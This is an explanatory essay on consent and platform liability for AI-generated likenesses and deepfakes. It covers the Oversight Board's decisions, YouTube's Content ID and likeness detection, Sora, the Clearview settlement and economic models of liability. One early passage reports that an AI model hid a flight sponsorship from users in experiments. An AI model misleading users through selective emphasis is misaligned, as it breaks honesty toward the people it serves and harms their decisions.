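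OpenAI says it is exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while drawing a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. Its models may also translate or edit sensitive material that a user supplies. They should assume that the user has the right to supply it, which means trusting the user about other people's rights. They may not add forbidden content, so this permission wouldn't cover undressing someone in a photograph.

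These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's summaries of its two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly concern teenagers and include no change in how models should treat outsiders.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI built to measure how closely its models follow the spec. The flight-booking experiments in the previous section also give reason for caution. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to mislead users through selective emphasis, yet Claude Opus 4.5 almost always hid the sponsorship when it suggested an alternative flight. That model came out before Anthropic published the constitution, so the result doesn't show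 that training on the document fails. It also concerns users, who at least take part in the conversation.

### How Meta's Oversight Board used consent

The Board's 2024 decision on explicit images covered two AI-generated nudes. One, posted on Instagram, resembled an Indian public figure. The other, posted on Facebook, showed someone groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure.

Meta defended removing both pictures by weighing interests: it judged their creative value to be minimal and the women's safety to matter more.

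The Oversight Board agreed with the result but based its reasoning on consent. It asked whether removal served a legitimate purpose and whether a milder measure would protect the women. It rejected warning labels because the harm comes from people seeing and sharing the pictures, even if they know they are fake. The Board weighed the women's rights against freedom of expression and gave no separate weight to viewers' enjoyment, so a larger audience would not have helped the case of the people who posted the pictures. It also asked Meta to replace the word "derogatory" in its rule with "non-consensual".

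Moderators rarely know whether the person in a picture agreed to it. The Board wanted them to treat signs of AI manipulation in a sexual image as evidence that the person did not consent, and accepted that this would sometimes remove images made with consent. It decided against presuming that all intimate images are non-consensual because that would remove too many legitimate ones.

Meta's rule already banned both pictures, but Meta enforced it differently for the two women. Meta had stored a copy of the American picture after news coverage of similar images, and its software removed the new post automatically. A user reported the Indian picture, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it. The same thing happened to the user's appeal. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. A private individual would be even less likely to attract the news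 coverage that protected the American woman.

In 2026 the Oversight Board returned to the problem in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, which concerns an Instagram video of a woman in a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. A user said that the video was AI-generated and imitated a friend, who had closed her account. Meta left it up for adults, saying it had no sign that the woman was a real person because she had not reported the video herself. The Board ordered its removal and declared AI impersonation of this kind "non-consensual by default". *Consent at the Centre*, a response from the human rights organisation WITNESS, stresses that this default applies whether or not the depicted person complains.

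Meta objected that it can't verify whether a stranger who reports a video speaks for the person in it, and that false reports could lead it to remove pictures that adults had chosen to share. The Oversight Board proposed that users name trusted friends or relatives who could report on their behalf. That would not have helped the woman in this case, who no longer had an account. Some members wanted to let people with accounts report for those without one. The Board also considered software to search the site for a user's face, but rejected it because it risked surveillance and bias. Almost two years after the first decision, Meta still had not replaced the word "derogatory" and said it did not expect to.

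## Consent, licensing and revenue shares

A rule that treats fake intimate pictures as non-consensual by default gives the depicted person a right to refuse. The law often gives people only the weaker right to be paid afterwards. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, explain how the two differ and when each works better.

An *entitlement* is the law's decision about who should win a conflict. Suppose the law entitles a homeowner to quiet. Under a *property rule*, a neighbour who wants to make noise has to buy her agreement at a price she accepts. Under a *liability rule*, he can make noise without her agreement if he pays a sum set by a court or other public body, even if she would have asked for more. Under an *inalienability rule*, she can't sell her quiet even if she wants to. A consent rule for pictures is a property rule, because the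 depicted person can refuse any offer.

### When each kind of right works

A property rule lets the people involved decide what something is worth to them, which is its great advantage but can sometimes block a worthwhile sale. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 people, who each own an equal parcel worth $8,000 to them, or $8 million in total. But any owner who guesses what the residents would pay has a reason to hold out for more than $10,000, the most they would pay per parcel on average. If enough owners do this, the town gives up on the park. Residents, meanwhile, are tempted to say they don't care about parks and let others pay. The town can avoid both problems by setting the land's value itself, paying the owners that amount and taxing the residents.

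Accidents are a simpler case. A driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone he might run over, so the law lets him drive and makes him pay for the injuries he causes.

The weakness of a liability rule is that losses can be hard to value. An owner who says that his parcel is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing, or he may value it that highly because he grew up there. Compulsory purchase pays him roughly the market price either way. With a fake nude, there isn't even a market price to start from. In the earlier example, a man gained 6 from a sexualised picture of his colleague and she lost 90. If he needs her agreement, he can't offer her enough to get it. If he only has to compensate her and the court sets the figure at 90, he doesn't make the picture either. But if the court has little evidence of her loss and awards 5, he makes the picture and still gains 1 after paying her.

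The same arithmetic can undermine a right to refuse. If the penalty for ignoring her refusal is only 5, he can accept the penalty and go ahead anyway.

A property rule therefore suits cases where the loss is personal and the few parties involved can find each other, while a liability rule suits cases with many parties and losses that an outsider can estimate fairly well. Calabresi and Melamed also give reasons for forbidding some sales altogether, including harm to third parties that may be too widespread or too hard to value, and the risk that people will make bargains that leave them worse off.

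The starting entitlement matters most when bargaining is expensive. Calabresi and Melamed point out that it then has almost the same effect as a ban on selling, because the expense prevents nearly all trades. The starting entitlement also makes some people richer than others. An actress can charge for the use of her likeness if she owns the right to it, but otherwise she would have to pay strangers not to use it.

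### Content ID's standing offer

A plain property rule works poorly for background music. A couple whose wedding video contains a pop song need permission from the owners of both the recording and the composition, which may be different companies. If the video would earn $2 from advertising and the owners would accept $1, everyone could gain from a deal, but finding the owners and agreeing terms would cost far more than $2.

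YouTube's Content ID system avoids most of that cost. A copyright owner supplies a *reference file*, such as a recording of a song, and states which rights it owns and where. Software then compares uploaded videos with the reference files. When it finds a match, it does what the owner chose in advance, which can be to block the video, run advertisements on it and take the revenue, or leave it up and track how many people watch. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* adds that the owner sometimes shares the revenue with the uploader and can choose different actions for different countries.

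This arrangement combines the two kinds of right. The song's owner can still refuse, as under a property rule. If it agrees, it takes whatever advertising money the video makes under YouTube's terms, so nobody has to negotiate over each wedding video. The owner would gain nothing by holding out for $500, because the couple would replace the song.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that claims rose by 14% over the year before and that copyright owners chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of them. By December 2024, Content ID had paid owners over $12 billion. Most owners evidently preferred payment when they had both a right to refuse and an easy way to be paid.

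Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the 2025 claims, or about 12.8 million. They won 67% of these disputes, and those who appealed after losing won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases neither side conceded, and the copyright owner had to sue or drop the matter. Fewer than 1% of those cases led to a lawsuit.

The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the claims are accurate. An uploader may not know her rights, may fear a penalty, or may not think a few cents of advertising revenue is worth the trouble. On the other hand, an uploader who disputes a claim also wins if the claimant lets the deadline pass, so a win doesn't always prove that the claim was wrong.

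Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested Content ID more directly by uploading several thousand videos in private mode, so that it would scan them but nobody would watch them. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The first figure comes from classical recordings that people were free to use, so it doesn't mean that 45% of all claims are wrong. The researchers thought the technology was advanced and blamed the wrongful flags on "copyright trolls", who claim music they have no right to claim. They attributed much of the imbalance between large and small owners to YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID.

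False ownership claims are an old problem. Paul Keller, writing for the Communia Association, explained that no authoritative register of copyright exists, so a filter generally has to accept any claim to a work unless somebody else claims it too. NBC Universal and National Geographic both wrongly claimed NASA's freely available footage of the 2020 Crew Dragon launch, and other people's clips of it were taken down. Filters also can't account for context. YouTube and Facebook blocked a report from an anti-racism protest because songs by 2Pac and Marvin Gaye were playing behind an interview. Sometimes the match is wrong, as when a claim on one record-setting *Super Mario Bros.* run took down videos of other players' nearly identical runs.

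When a false Content ID claim diverts revenue to a copyright owner, the uploader loses that money and has to notice the error and object. Copyright owners agreed to take part in Content ID partly because it gave them this power over uploaders.

Few owners can use it directly. In 2025, 7,626 had access and 4,454 used it, and they accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site. Another 295,531 people and companies sent removal requests through a web form, which has no revenue option. YouTube defends the restriction by pointing to abuse of the form, which is open to everyone. TorrentFreak reports that YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's removal requests in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership, and that attempted abuse was over ten times as common there as in the other tools. This abuse is a good reason to check applicants, but a weaker reason to reserve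 the revenue option for owners with large catalogues.

### YouTube's version for faces

YouTube's likeness detection applies a similar idea to people. Someone enrols with an official identity document and a short video of her face. Software looks for that face in uploaded videos and shows her the matches, and she can ask YouTube to remove any that AI has generated or altered. YouTube opened the tool in October 2025 to members of its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with established creators. In 2026 it began extending access to some politicians, officials and journalists.

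YouTube handles likeness claims separately from copyright claims. A copyright owner using Content ID chooses in advance what happens to matching videos. A person enrolled in likeness detection requests removal, and YouTube decides after considering whether the video is realistic, is parody or shows a public figure. At launch, likeness detection had no option to take the video's revenue. The enrolled person therefore has less protection than a property rule would give her, because YouTube makes the final decision, and less than a liability rule would give her, because nobody pays her if the video stays up.

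A depicted person also has to hand over data about her face to learn whether anyone is misusing her face. Meta's Oversight Board rejected a face search partly because it feared surveillance. Voluntary enrolment partly addresses that fear, but it leaves out people who have never heard of the tool, who are just as likely to need it.

### Faces and characters in Sora

OpenAI's Sora app, released on 30 September 2025, let people generate short videos from written descriptions and share them in a feed. It launched with different defaults for faces and for fictional characters.

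OpenAI required living people to record themselves before they could appear in other people's videos. They could then let everyone, only people they approved, or nobody else use their likeness, and could change that choice later. But OpenAI allowed many copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, and within days famous cartoon characters appeared throughout the feed.

On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that copyright owners would get finer control, closer to the opt-in system for faces, and that the company would try sharing revenue with those who agreed. The original default, which required owners to file an objection form, was less of a burden on film studios than on an illustrator with one popular character. But the studios also had lawyers and rights they could license, and OpenAI announced the change within three days.

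The rule for faces didn't stop people from making videos of the dead, and in mid-October OpenAI paused those of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. The actor Bryan Cranston also found that users had generated his likeness without his permission. After he took this to his union, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and issued a joint statement with him, the union and several talent agencies.

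In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it was closing the app, and the Disney deal collapsed. Sora shows how quickly a company can change a default when large rights holders object, but it provides almost no evidence about whether sharing revenue would have worked.

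### A share in the company that took your photograph

Clearview AI sells what it calls a search engine for faces. It copied photographs from public websites, and its software measures the faces in them. A customer with a picture of a stranger can then find other pictures of the same person and the pages they came from, which may reveal the person's name, friends or religion. The people in the photographs are clearly outsiders, because Clearview never asked their permission and most will never know they are in the database.

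Several groups of people whose photos Clearview had collected sued after the *New York Times* exposed the business in 2020. Illinois residents had the strongest case because of a state law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It sets damages at $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. But Clearview couldn't pay such sums to millions of people. A retired judge who mediated the settlement talks said it couldn't pay even tens of millions of dollars.

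Clearview AI agreed to settle with the people in its database by giving them a claim to a share of the company, according to Judge Hamilton's opinion for the appeals court, *In re Clearview AI* (2026). If Clearview went public, merged with another company or was bought by one, they would receive the value of a 23% stake, which later investments could dilute. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the claim or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The lower court accepted an estimate that the company was worth $225 million in January 2024, which would make the stake worth about $52 million. Split equally, that would give each person about $52 before legal fees if a million people claimed, or about $1 if 50 million did.

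The settlement put no new limits on Clearview's business, and the company's victims would earn more if it sold more searches. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, says in *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* that the deal made people endorse the activity they had sued over. The objectors also quoted a law review comment by Margaret Schaack, which criticised such settlements for "transforming victims into shareholders".

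Sharing profit with outsiders also gives a company no economic reason to reduce the harm it causes them. In the earlier example, a video site made a profit of 640 while outsiders lost 1,600. Giving the outsiders 23% of the profit would return about 147 to them, but the company would still charge the same price and attract the same number of viewers, because whatever maximises its whole profit also maximises 77% of it. A charge that rose with the harm would change the company's behaviour, and so would an injunction (a court order to stop).

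Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal, as Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), they argued that the deal was unfair without an injunction and that Clearview should at least let everyone covered by the settlement opt out.

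The appeals court wasn't persuaded that such a deal is inherently unfair. Hamilton noted that the alternative to an uncertain stake was probably Clearview's bankruptcy, which could have left the victims with nothing. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred Clearview from giving private customers access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. The nationwide privacy claims were untested. The database has helped solve crimes and clear innocent people, and the court thought legislators should decide whether such benefits justify its dangers. Hamilton also mentioned Schaack's suggestion of a market where people uneasy about owning a stake could sell it to other claimants.

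Even so, on 13 July 2026 the court threw out the approval of the Clearview settlement and sent the case back. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Everyone who agreed to this for the claimants came from one of those four states. The court objected that nobody had spoken solely for the people who got one share, though it didn't say the ratios were wrong. A new settlement will need a separate representative for that group, and the lower court will have to examine Clearview's finances itself before approving a similar deal.

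### Likeness rights in law

Whether people can refuse also depends on the state they live in. Clearview has let residents of some states opt out where new privacy laws required it, but residents of other states may not have that option. If a company uses a Californian's likeness commercially without permission, that person can claim $750 or more, plus any profits the company made from it, while other states offer less.

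The NO FAKES bill, which US senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a single federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's face or voice. It would cover private people as well as celebrities, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. People could license their likenesses, but an adult's licence could last no more than ten years. This limit borrows from the idea of inalienability, that some rights should not be sold. Without it, a young actor who needs work might sign away his face for life, including the right to refuse particular uses of it.

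Denmark's government circulated a draft amendment to the country's copyright act in July 2025 that would let anyone object when others share realistic digital imitations of their body, face or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, and the draft would allow parody and satire. Neither proposal had become law by the start of 2026.

A licence or a right to object would help people who discover an imitation and can identify who is responsible for it. Because neither does much about anonymous uploaders, the NO FAKES bill would also require platforms to act on complaints.

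### The tenant, the landlord and the city

Who holds the right to decide can matter as much as what the right allows. Filippas and Horton (2018) show this in *The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors* for home-sharing sites such as Airbnb, where a tenant who rents out her flat keeps the money while her neighbours hear the noise.

Suppose a building has ten flats. Each tenant can earn 30 a month from guests after her own costs, and each flat's guests cost every other tenant 5. If tenants decide for themselves, all ten will host, since each gains 30. But each also loses 45 from the guests of the other nine, so each ends up 15 worse off than if nobody hosted.

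If the landlord decides whether to allow hosting, he bans it, because tenants will pay 15 less to live in a building full of guests. As other landlords do the same, rooms for visitors become scarce and the income from hosting rises. When that income reaches 45, tenants will pay the same rent whether or not a building allows guests, so landlords have no reason to change their policies. The income from hosting then equals its cost to the neighbours, so the amount of hosting is efficient.

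A city government that cares only about its residents will allow too little hosting, because keeping rooms scarce raises the price that visitors pay.

| Who decides | Whose interests count | Amount of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenant | Her own | Too much |
| Each landlord | All the building's tenants, through the rent | Efficient |
| A city that serves only residents | Residents, but not visitors | Too little |

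The model predicts that landlords can't charge more for one policy than for the other. Filippas and Horton tested this on New York rental listings, using permission to sublet as a stand-in because home-sharing was still new. Flats that allowed subletting had higher rents, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the flats' other features. That fits the prediction, although subletting for months differs from hosting strangers for a weekend.

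The landlord gets it right because hosts and neighbours both pay him rent. YouTube is in a roughly similar position with music, since it needs both uploaders and record companies and loses money if it treats either badly enough. A platform doesn't depend on a depicted person for revenue, so it lacks the landlord's incentive to weigh her interests when it decides on her behalf. Filippas and Horton's result also assumes that the noise stays inside the building, but a fake picture of a woman harms her at work and on every site where someone reposts it.

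The city's example is also a warning for lawmakers. A body that heard only from depicted people would probably forbid too much, because readers of a satirical magazine, like the city's visitors, would have no say.

### Why catalogues earned a price

Record companies and film studios had songs and characters that YouTube and OpenAI wanted, and they could sue for large sums. That explains much of why platforms treated them differently from depicted people, but the companies also wanted something platforms could easily give. A record company is usually glad when more people hear a song, as long as it gets paid, while a woman in a fake nude wants fewer people to see it. If 10,000 people watch a video and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, the video earns only $50. Offering her that money would be an insult, and accepting it would give her a share in what she wanted to stop, as with Clearview.

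A removal form isn't necessarily a worse remedy than a share of the revenue. For most private people, removal is the right kind of remedy, but a form is a weak way to get it because the depicted person has to find the picture, prove who she is, persuade the platform and start again when someone posts another copy.

Large rights owners can do this work at a much lower cost per claim. The owners who used Content ID in 2025 averaged about 560,000 claims each, so they can afford staff and software to manage them. A private person may have one claim in her life, and it may be just as hard to prove. Actors like Cranston are somewhere in between, since he had a union and agents who could negotiate for many performers at once. They might well earn money from licensing if the law gives them a right to sell.

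Holding a copyright doesn't guarantee that a platform will enforce it effectively. Independent record companies have the same legal rights as the major ones, but Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID enforced the major companies' rights more effectively.

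## What liability does to a platform's incentives

Record companies could bargain with YouTube partly because they could sue it and it had plenty of money. A depicted person often has nobody worth suing, because the man who made the picture may be anonymous, live abroad or have no savings. A lawsuit is not much of a threat to someone who is *judgment-proof*, meaning that he can't pay for the harm he causes or that his victims can't find and sue him.

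*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) describes GirlsDoPorn, a studio that promised young women that their videos would never appear online. It then put the videos on Pornhub, where its channel drew more than 600 million views, and sent links to the women's families and employers. Twenty-two of the women won $12.8 million in court, but the studio had moved money abroad and declared bankruptcy. Many of the women had asked Pornhub to remove the videos. Pornhub left them up, probably because it knew that Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

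Pornhub would have had more reason to listen to complaints if the law had made it pay the damages the studio couldn't. How much a platform should pay is harder to decide, and it isn't always the full cost of the harm.

### Harmful firms and safe firms

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that gives firms access to users and charges every firm the same price per interaction. Some firms are harmful and others are safe, but the platform can't tell them apart unless it pays to screen them. Screening catches some of the harmful firms, and catching more of them gets steadily more expensive. When someone is hurt, a court can order the firm, the platform or both to pay damages.

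In the basic version, the victims are users who can't refuse the interaction, such as members of a social network who see a fraudulent advertisement. Hua and Spier note that the analysis is the same if the victims are bystanders, so it also applies to a depicted person who has never used the platform.

Take a platform with 100 firms, 20 of them harmful, where each incident causes damage of 20.

| Per interaction | Harmful firm | Safe firm |
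|---|---|---|
| Gain before paying the platform | 10 | 6 |
| Probability of harm | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm | 16 | 2 |
| Gain minus expected harm | −6 | 4 |

None of the firms can pay damages. The platform charges 6, the most a safe firm will pay, and earns 600. If it charged 10, the safe firms would leave and it would earn only 200 from the 20 harmful firms that stayed. Because a higher price drives out the safe firms first, the platform can remove the harmful ones only by screening.

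If the platform isn't liable either, it has no reason to pay to find and expel harmful firms, because it earns 6 from each. It keeps all 20, although each one leaves society worse off by 6.

Now suppose a court makes the platform pay an amount *L* each time someone is hurt. The platform's profit on a harmful firm becomes 6 − 0.8*L*, which stays positive until *L* reaches 7.5. Below that point, liability compensates victims but doesn't remove any harmful firms. Above it, the platform loses money on each harmful firm and begins to screen. When *L* is 15, the platform loses 6 on each one, the same as society does, so it screens the right amount. When *L* is 20, the full damage, it loses 10 and screens too much. The extra 4 is the harmful firm's own profit, which society loses when the platform blocks the firm but which was never part of the platform's earnings.

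How much this matters depends on the cost of screening. Suppose catching a share *s* of the harmful firms costs 200*s*². Catching 30% then costs 18, and catching 50% costs 50.

| Damages the platform pays per incident | Its profit on each harmful firm | Harmful firms caught | Total gains minus harm and screening costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 200 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 10 | −2 | 10% | 210 |
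| 15 | −6 | 30% | 218 |
| 20 | −10 | 50% | 210 |

Full liability wastes some money here, but it is still better than no liability. Even the ideal amount of liability leaves 14 of the 20 harmful firms on the platform, because finding those 14 would cost more than the harm they do minus what they and the platform gain.

The case for stopping at 15 depends on counting a harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society, which is open to dispute. Many people would give no weight to profit from selling fake nudes of real women. If we leave out the firm's profit of 4, each harmful firm costs society a net 10, and full liability of 20 is exactly right. If we also leave out the 6 that the platform earns from the firm, the cost is 16 and the platform should pay 27.5 per incident, more than the damage itself.

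The figures also depend on every victim suing. If only one in ten does, an award of 15 costs the platform an average of 1.5 per incident, and it stops screening. The court would have to award 150 to have the same effect. Spier and Van Loo recommend increasing damages in this way when many victims stay silent. GirlsDoPorn may have had as many as 400 victims. The court awarded the 22 who sued about $8.5 million in compensation. At the same average, compensation for all 400 would have been roughly $155 million.

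### Firms that can pay part of the damage

If harmful firms had to pay for all the harm they cause, they would stay away, and the platform wouldn't need to be liable. Making them pay even part of it can be enough. Suppose every firm can pay 10 of the 20. A harmful firm then expects to pay 8 in damages and gains only 2 by joining, while a safe firm expects to pay 1 and gains 5. The platform can charge 2 and serve everyone, earning 200, or charge 5 and serve only the safe firms, earning 400. It will choose the higher price, which keeps out the harmful firms without any screening.

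If firms can pay only 7, the platform earns 440 by serving everyone at a price of 4.4 and 424 by serving only the safe firms at 5.3, so it keeps the harmful firms. But if the platform must pay slightly more than 1 per incident, serving only the safe firms becomes more profitable. A small liability is therefore enough to make a platform drop harmful customers when it earns little from them.

Hua and Spier add that an application fee or a bond would help deter risky firms. But a platform that faces no liability has no reason to require either from firms that can pay almost nothing in damages. Civitai and Fiverr are probably closer to this case, since a person selling deepfakes for a few dollars is unlikely to have many assets a court could seize.

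### Why careful buyers don't protect outsiders

Buyers on a marketplace can refuse a deal, so a platform may lose money when buyers expect harm. Hua and Spier adapt the model to this case. Suppose a product is worth 10 to a buyer. It costs harmful firms nothing to make and safe firms 4, and buyers can't tell the two versions apart. The risks are the same as before.

If all the harm falls on buyers and they know the average risk, they expect to lose 4.8 per purchase when all 100 firms are selling. They will pay 5.2, which leaves a safe firm 1.2 after its costs. The platform can take that 1.2 as its fee and earn 120. With only the safe firms, buyers expect to lose 2 and will pay 8, so the platform can charge 4 and earn 320. Expelling the harmful firms is therefore worth 200 to the platform but only 120 to society. Liability is unnecessary here, since the platform already has a reason to screen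 too much.

If the harm falls entirely on outsiders, buyers will pay any firm 10. The platform earns 600 with all the firms and 480 with only the safe ones, so it again has no reason to screen. For example, someone ordering a fake nude on Fiverr knows what he is buying, and being careful about his purchase does not protect the woman depicted.

Even buyers who bear all the harm themselves may need some help from the law. They can reward a platform for screening only if they can see how much it screens. Otherwise the platform can earn their trust and then cut its safety staff. Children and others who underestimate the danger will also keep paying too much.

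### Strict liability and negligence

Under *strict liability*, a platform pays for harm however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if its precautions fell short of the legal standard. Hua and Spier (2023) find in *Platform Liability Rules* that both rules can lead a platform to take the right precautions but can result in different numbers of users.

Suppose that reasonable precautions by the video site from the earlier sections still leave harm to outsiders of 4 per viewer. Under negligence, a careful site owes nothing for this harm, so it charges each viewer 2 and attracts 80 viewers. Under strict liability, the site pays for the harm, which adds 4 to the cost of serving each viewer. Its most profitable price rises to 4, and its audience falls to 60. Hua and Spier likewise find that negligence leads to more participation than strict liability when victims are bystanders and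 the price is positive.

If the site earns 16 per viewer from advertising and can't charge less than zero, its best price is zero under both rules, so the audience is 100 either way. The site pays victims more under strict liability. For a free social network, the choice between the two rules may therefore affect victims' compensation more than the number of users.

Strict liability also means courts don't have to decide how much moderation is reasonable, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. Spier and Van Loo expect strict liability to bring many more lawsuits, though simpler ones. They favour negligence in ordinary cases, where reasonable care prevents most of the harm, and would consider strict liability for platforms that carry material as dangerous as child pornography.

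### A tax on viewers

Governments could instead tax the activity that causes the harm. The usual advice is to set the tax equal to the harm, but in 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that this can backfire when the seller has market power. The seller's mark-up already keeps some customers away, and the tax drives away more.

With harm of 8 per viewer, the video site already has the efficient audience of 80. A tax of 8 per viewer raises the price from 2 to 6 and cuts the audience to 40. Total value, including the tax revenue, falls from 320 to 240.

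| Harm per viewer | Total value with no tax | With a tax equal to the harm | With the best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 640 | 540 | 720 (a subsidy of 8) |
| 8 | 320 | 240 | 320 (no tax) |
| 12 | 0 | 60 | 80 (a tax of 8) |
| 20 | −640 | 0 | 0 (any tax that closes the site) |

A tax equal to the harm does more good than no tax only when the harm is greater than about 10.7 per viewer. Strict liability has the same drawback if the platform can't prevent the harm, because it adds to the cost of every viewer. In the previous example, the audience of 60 produces a total value of 540, while the audience of 80 under negligence produces 640.

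The comparison changes when prevention is cheap. The site in the earlier example could prevent all of the harm by spending 0.50 per viewer to check that everyone in a video had agreed to appear. A flat tax on viewers gives it no reason to do so, because it owes the same amount whether or not it checks. If it is liable for the harm, it will pay for the check as soon as its expected damages exceed 0.50 per viewer. With harm of 8 per viewer, total value then rises from 320 to about 901. Buchanan's point is therefore a good reason to avoid taxing a platform's size, but it gives little reason to excuse the platform from cheap precautions.

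### Filters that block the wrong things

The analysis so far assumes that screening removes only harmful firms, but real filters also remove some safe ones. Hua and Spier find that the platform should then face the same liability or more, because losing the safe firms' fees makes it reluctant to screen. People who worry about free speech usually conclude that it should face less.

The disagreement comes from who benefits from lawful content. In Hua and Spier's basic model, when none of the firms can pay damages, the platform charges a safe firm a price equal to its entire gain. The platform therefore loses at least as much as society does when it blocks a safe firm by mistake. By contrast, a social network might earn a fraction of a cent from a post that exposes a corrupt mayor, so it would lose little by removing it.

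To see how this can go wrong, imagine 1,000 uploads, 50 of which infringe copyright. A filter catches 40 of these and wrongly blocks 190 of the 950 lawful ones. Each infringement costs the copyright owner 30, each lawful upload is worth 10 to its creator and viewers, and every upload earns the platform 1 in advertising. The filter prevents losses of 1,200 but destroys lawful content worth 1,900. If the platform must pay for the full harm, it will use the filter anyway, since it saves 1,200 in damages and gives up only 230 in advertising. (With 100 infringing uploads and the same error rates, the filter would be worth using.)

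*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem when the copyright owner is an outsider. It starts from *notice and takedown*, under which a platform has to remove content after a valid complaint but doesn't have to look for it. A platform that removes content promptly after a complaint owes nothing, so it spends too little on filtering and waits for complaints. It also has little reason to contest a bad complaint, because checking takes staff time and a wrong refusal could be expensive. The rule can therefore lead platforms to leave too much infringing material online and remove too much lawful material.

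De Chiara and colleagues propose that a platform should expect to pay something whenever someone detects an infringement, even if it removes the material quickly. *The Economics of Online Copyright*, the team's summary of the work, explains that the payment should also reflect what the content is worth to users and creators, and could go to the state. The team also proposes that copyright owners pay a penalty if a platform refuses their request and a court agrees with the platform. They warn that making platforms liable without penalising careless complaints may backfire.

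Both changes need a regulator who knows a lot about filters and the harm from infringements. The penalty is also much better suited to record companies, which send thousands of automated complaints, than to private people. A woman depicted in a fake nude may already be afraid of drawing attention to it, and the risk of a fine would give her another reason not to report it.

### The argument over immunity

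Spier and Van Loo think American law got the economics wrong when it gave platforms broad immunity. Lawmakers feared that liability would stifle a young industry, and they expected market pressure to make platforms police themselves. That pressure is weakest when victims are outsiders. Platforms can also now automate much of the screening that seemed impractical in the 1990s. Facebook, for example, disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely automatically.

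Spier and Van Loo's evidence on innovation comes from other industries. One study found that manufacturers spent more on research as their liability risk rose from low to moderate levels, and less when it became high. Another found that inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices where the law capped damages for pain and suffering. A third linked greater liability to about 20% more small companies in the American economy, which Spier and Van Loo take as evidence against the fear that liability favours big business. But small companies were moving into hazardous work, perhaps partly because they had little to lose in a lawsuit, which would be another case of the judgment-proof problem.

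None of these studies concerns platforms, so while they are decent evidence against the claim that any liability stops innovation, they are weak evidence about how much liability a social network could bear. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Studies of American injury cases find that victims receive only about 40 to 57 cents of each dollar defendants pay.

Spier and Van Loo accept that liability for the full harm can lead platforms to remove too much. In one of their examples, a post is worth 15 to users, earns the platform 30 and does 40 of harm to others, for a net gain of 5. Damages of 40 would make the platform delete it. They would subtract the users' benefit and set damages at 25, so the platform would keep the post. This works well for a harsh but useful restaurant review. But if the same rule applied to a fake nude, the woman depicted could claim less the more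 viewers enjoyed it, which anyone who believes in a consent limit would reject. Spier and Van Loo themselves suggest holding platforms to a higher standard for sexually explicit content than for speech about elections.

The International Center for Law & Economics, in *The Law & Economics of Online Intermediary Liability* (2021), agrees that near-complete immunity lets too much harm go undeterred. But it wants reformers to consider the drawbacks of liability too, including lawsuits, extra moderation and fewer start-ups. It also mentions *collateral censorship*, in which platforms remove lawful speech to protect themselves from liability. In its view, few reform proposals had weighed these effects with any rigour.

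The legal scholar Daphne Keller puts more weight on collateral censorship. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, she argues that platforms will remove more lawful speech as penalties increase for leaving illegal speech online. Her example is a German law that threatened fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove "obviously" unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Soon after it took effect, Twitter suspended a German satirical magazine's account.

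### How much lawful speech platforms remove

Researchers have found over-removal repeatedly, but mostly in copyright. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) published a list of studies and suggested that copyright dominates it because far more data are available. It added that small companies without money for lawyers may be especially likely to remove whatever someone complains about. Erickson and Kretschmer's review of 20 years of research on notice and takedown, in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, also draws on a database of copyright studies.

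The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* covers more than copyright. The researchers collected almost 1.3 million comments from Facebook and YouTube and examined those that were later deleted. In Sweden, 94.6% of the deleted comments on each site were legal, compared with 92.1% on Facebook and 87.5% on YouTube in France. The shares were highest in Germany, which the researchers suggest could be an effect of the German law.

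The high share of deleted comments that were legal doesn't show that fear of liability caused the deletions, because platforms also delete spam and insults that break their own rules, and most of that is legal. Sweden had no comparable law, yet nearly 95% of its deleted comments were legal. Germany's share could be at most about five percentage points higher, since it can't exceed 100%. The shares also don't show whether German users lost more legal comments in total. The German law may well have made platforms more cautious, but the comparison can't show by how much.

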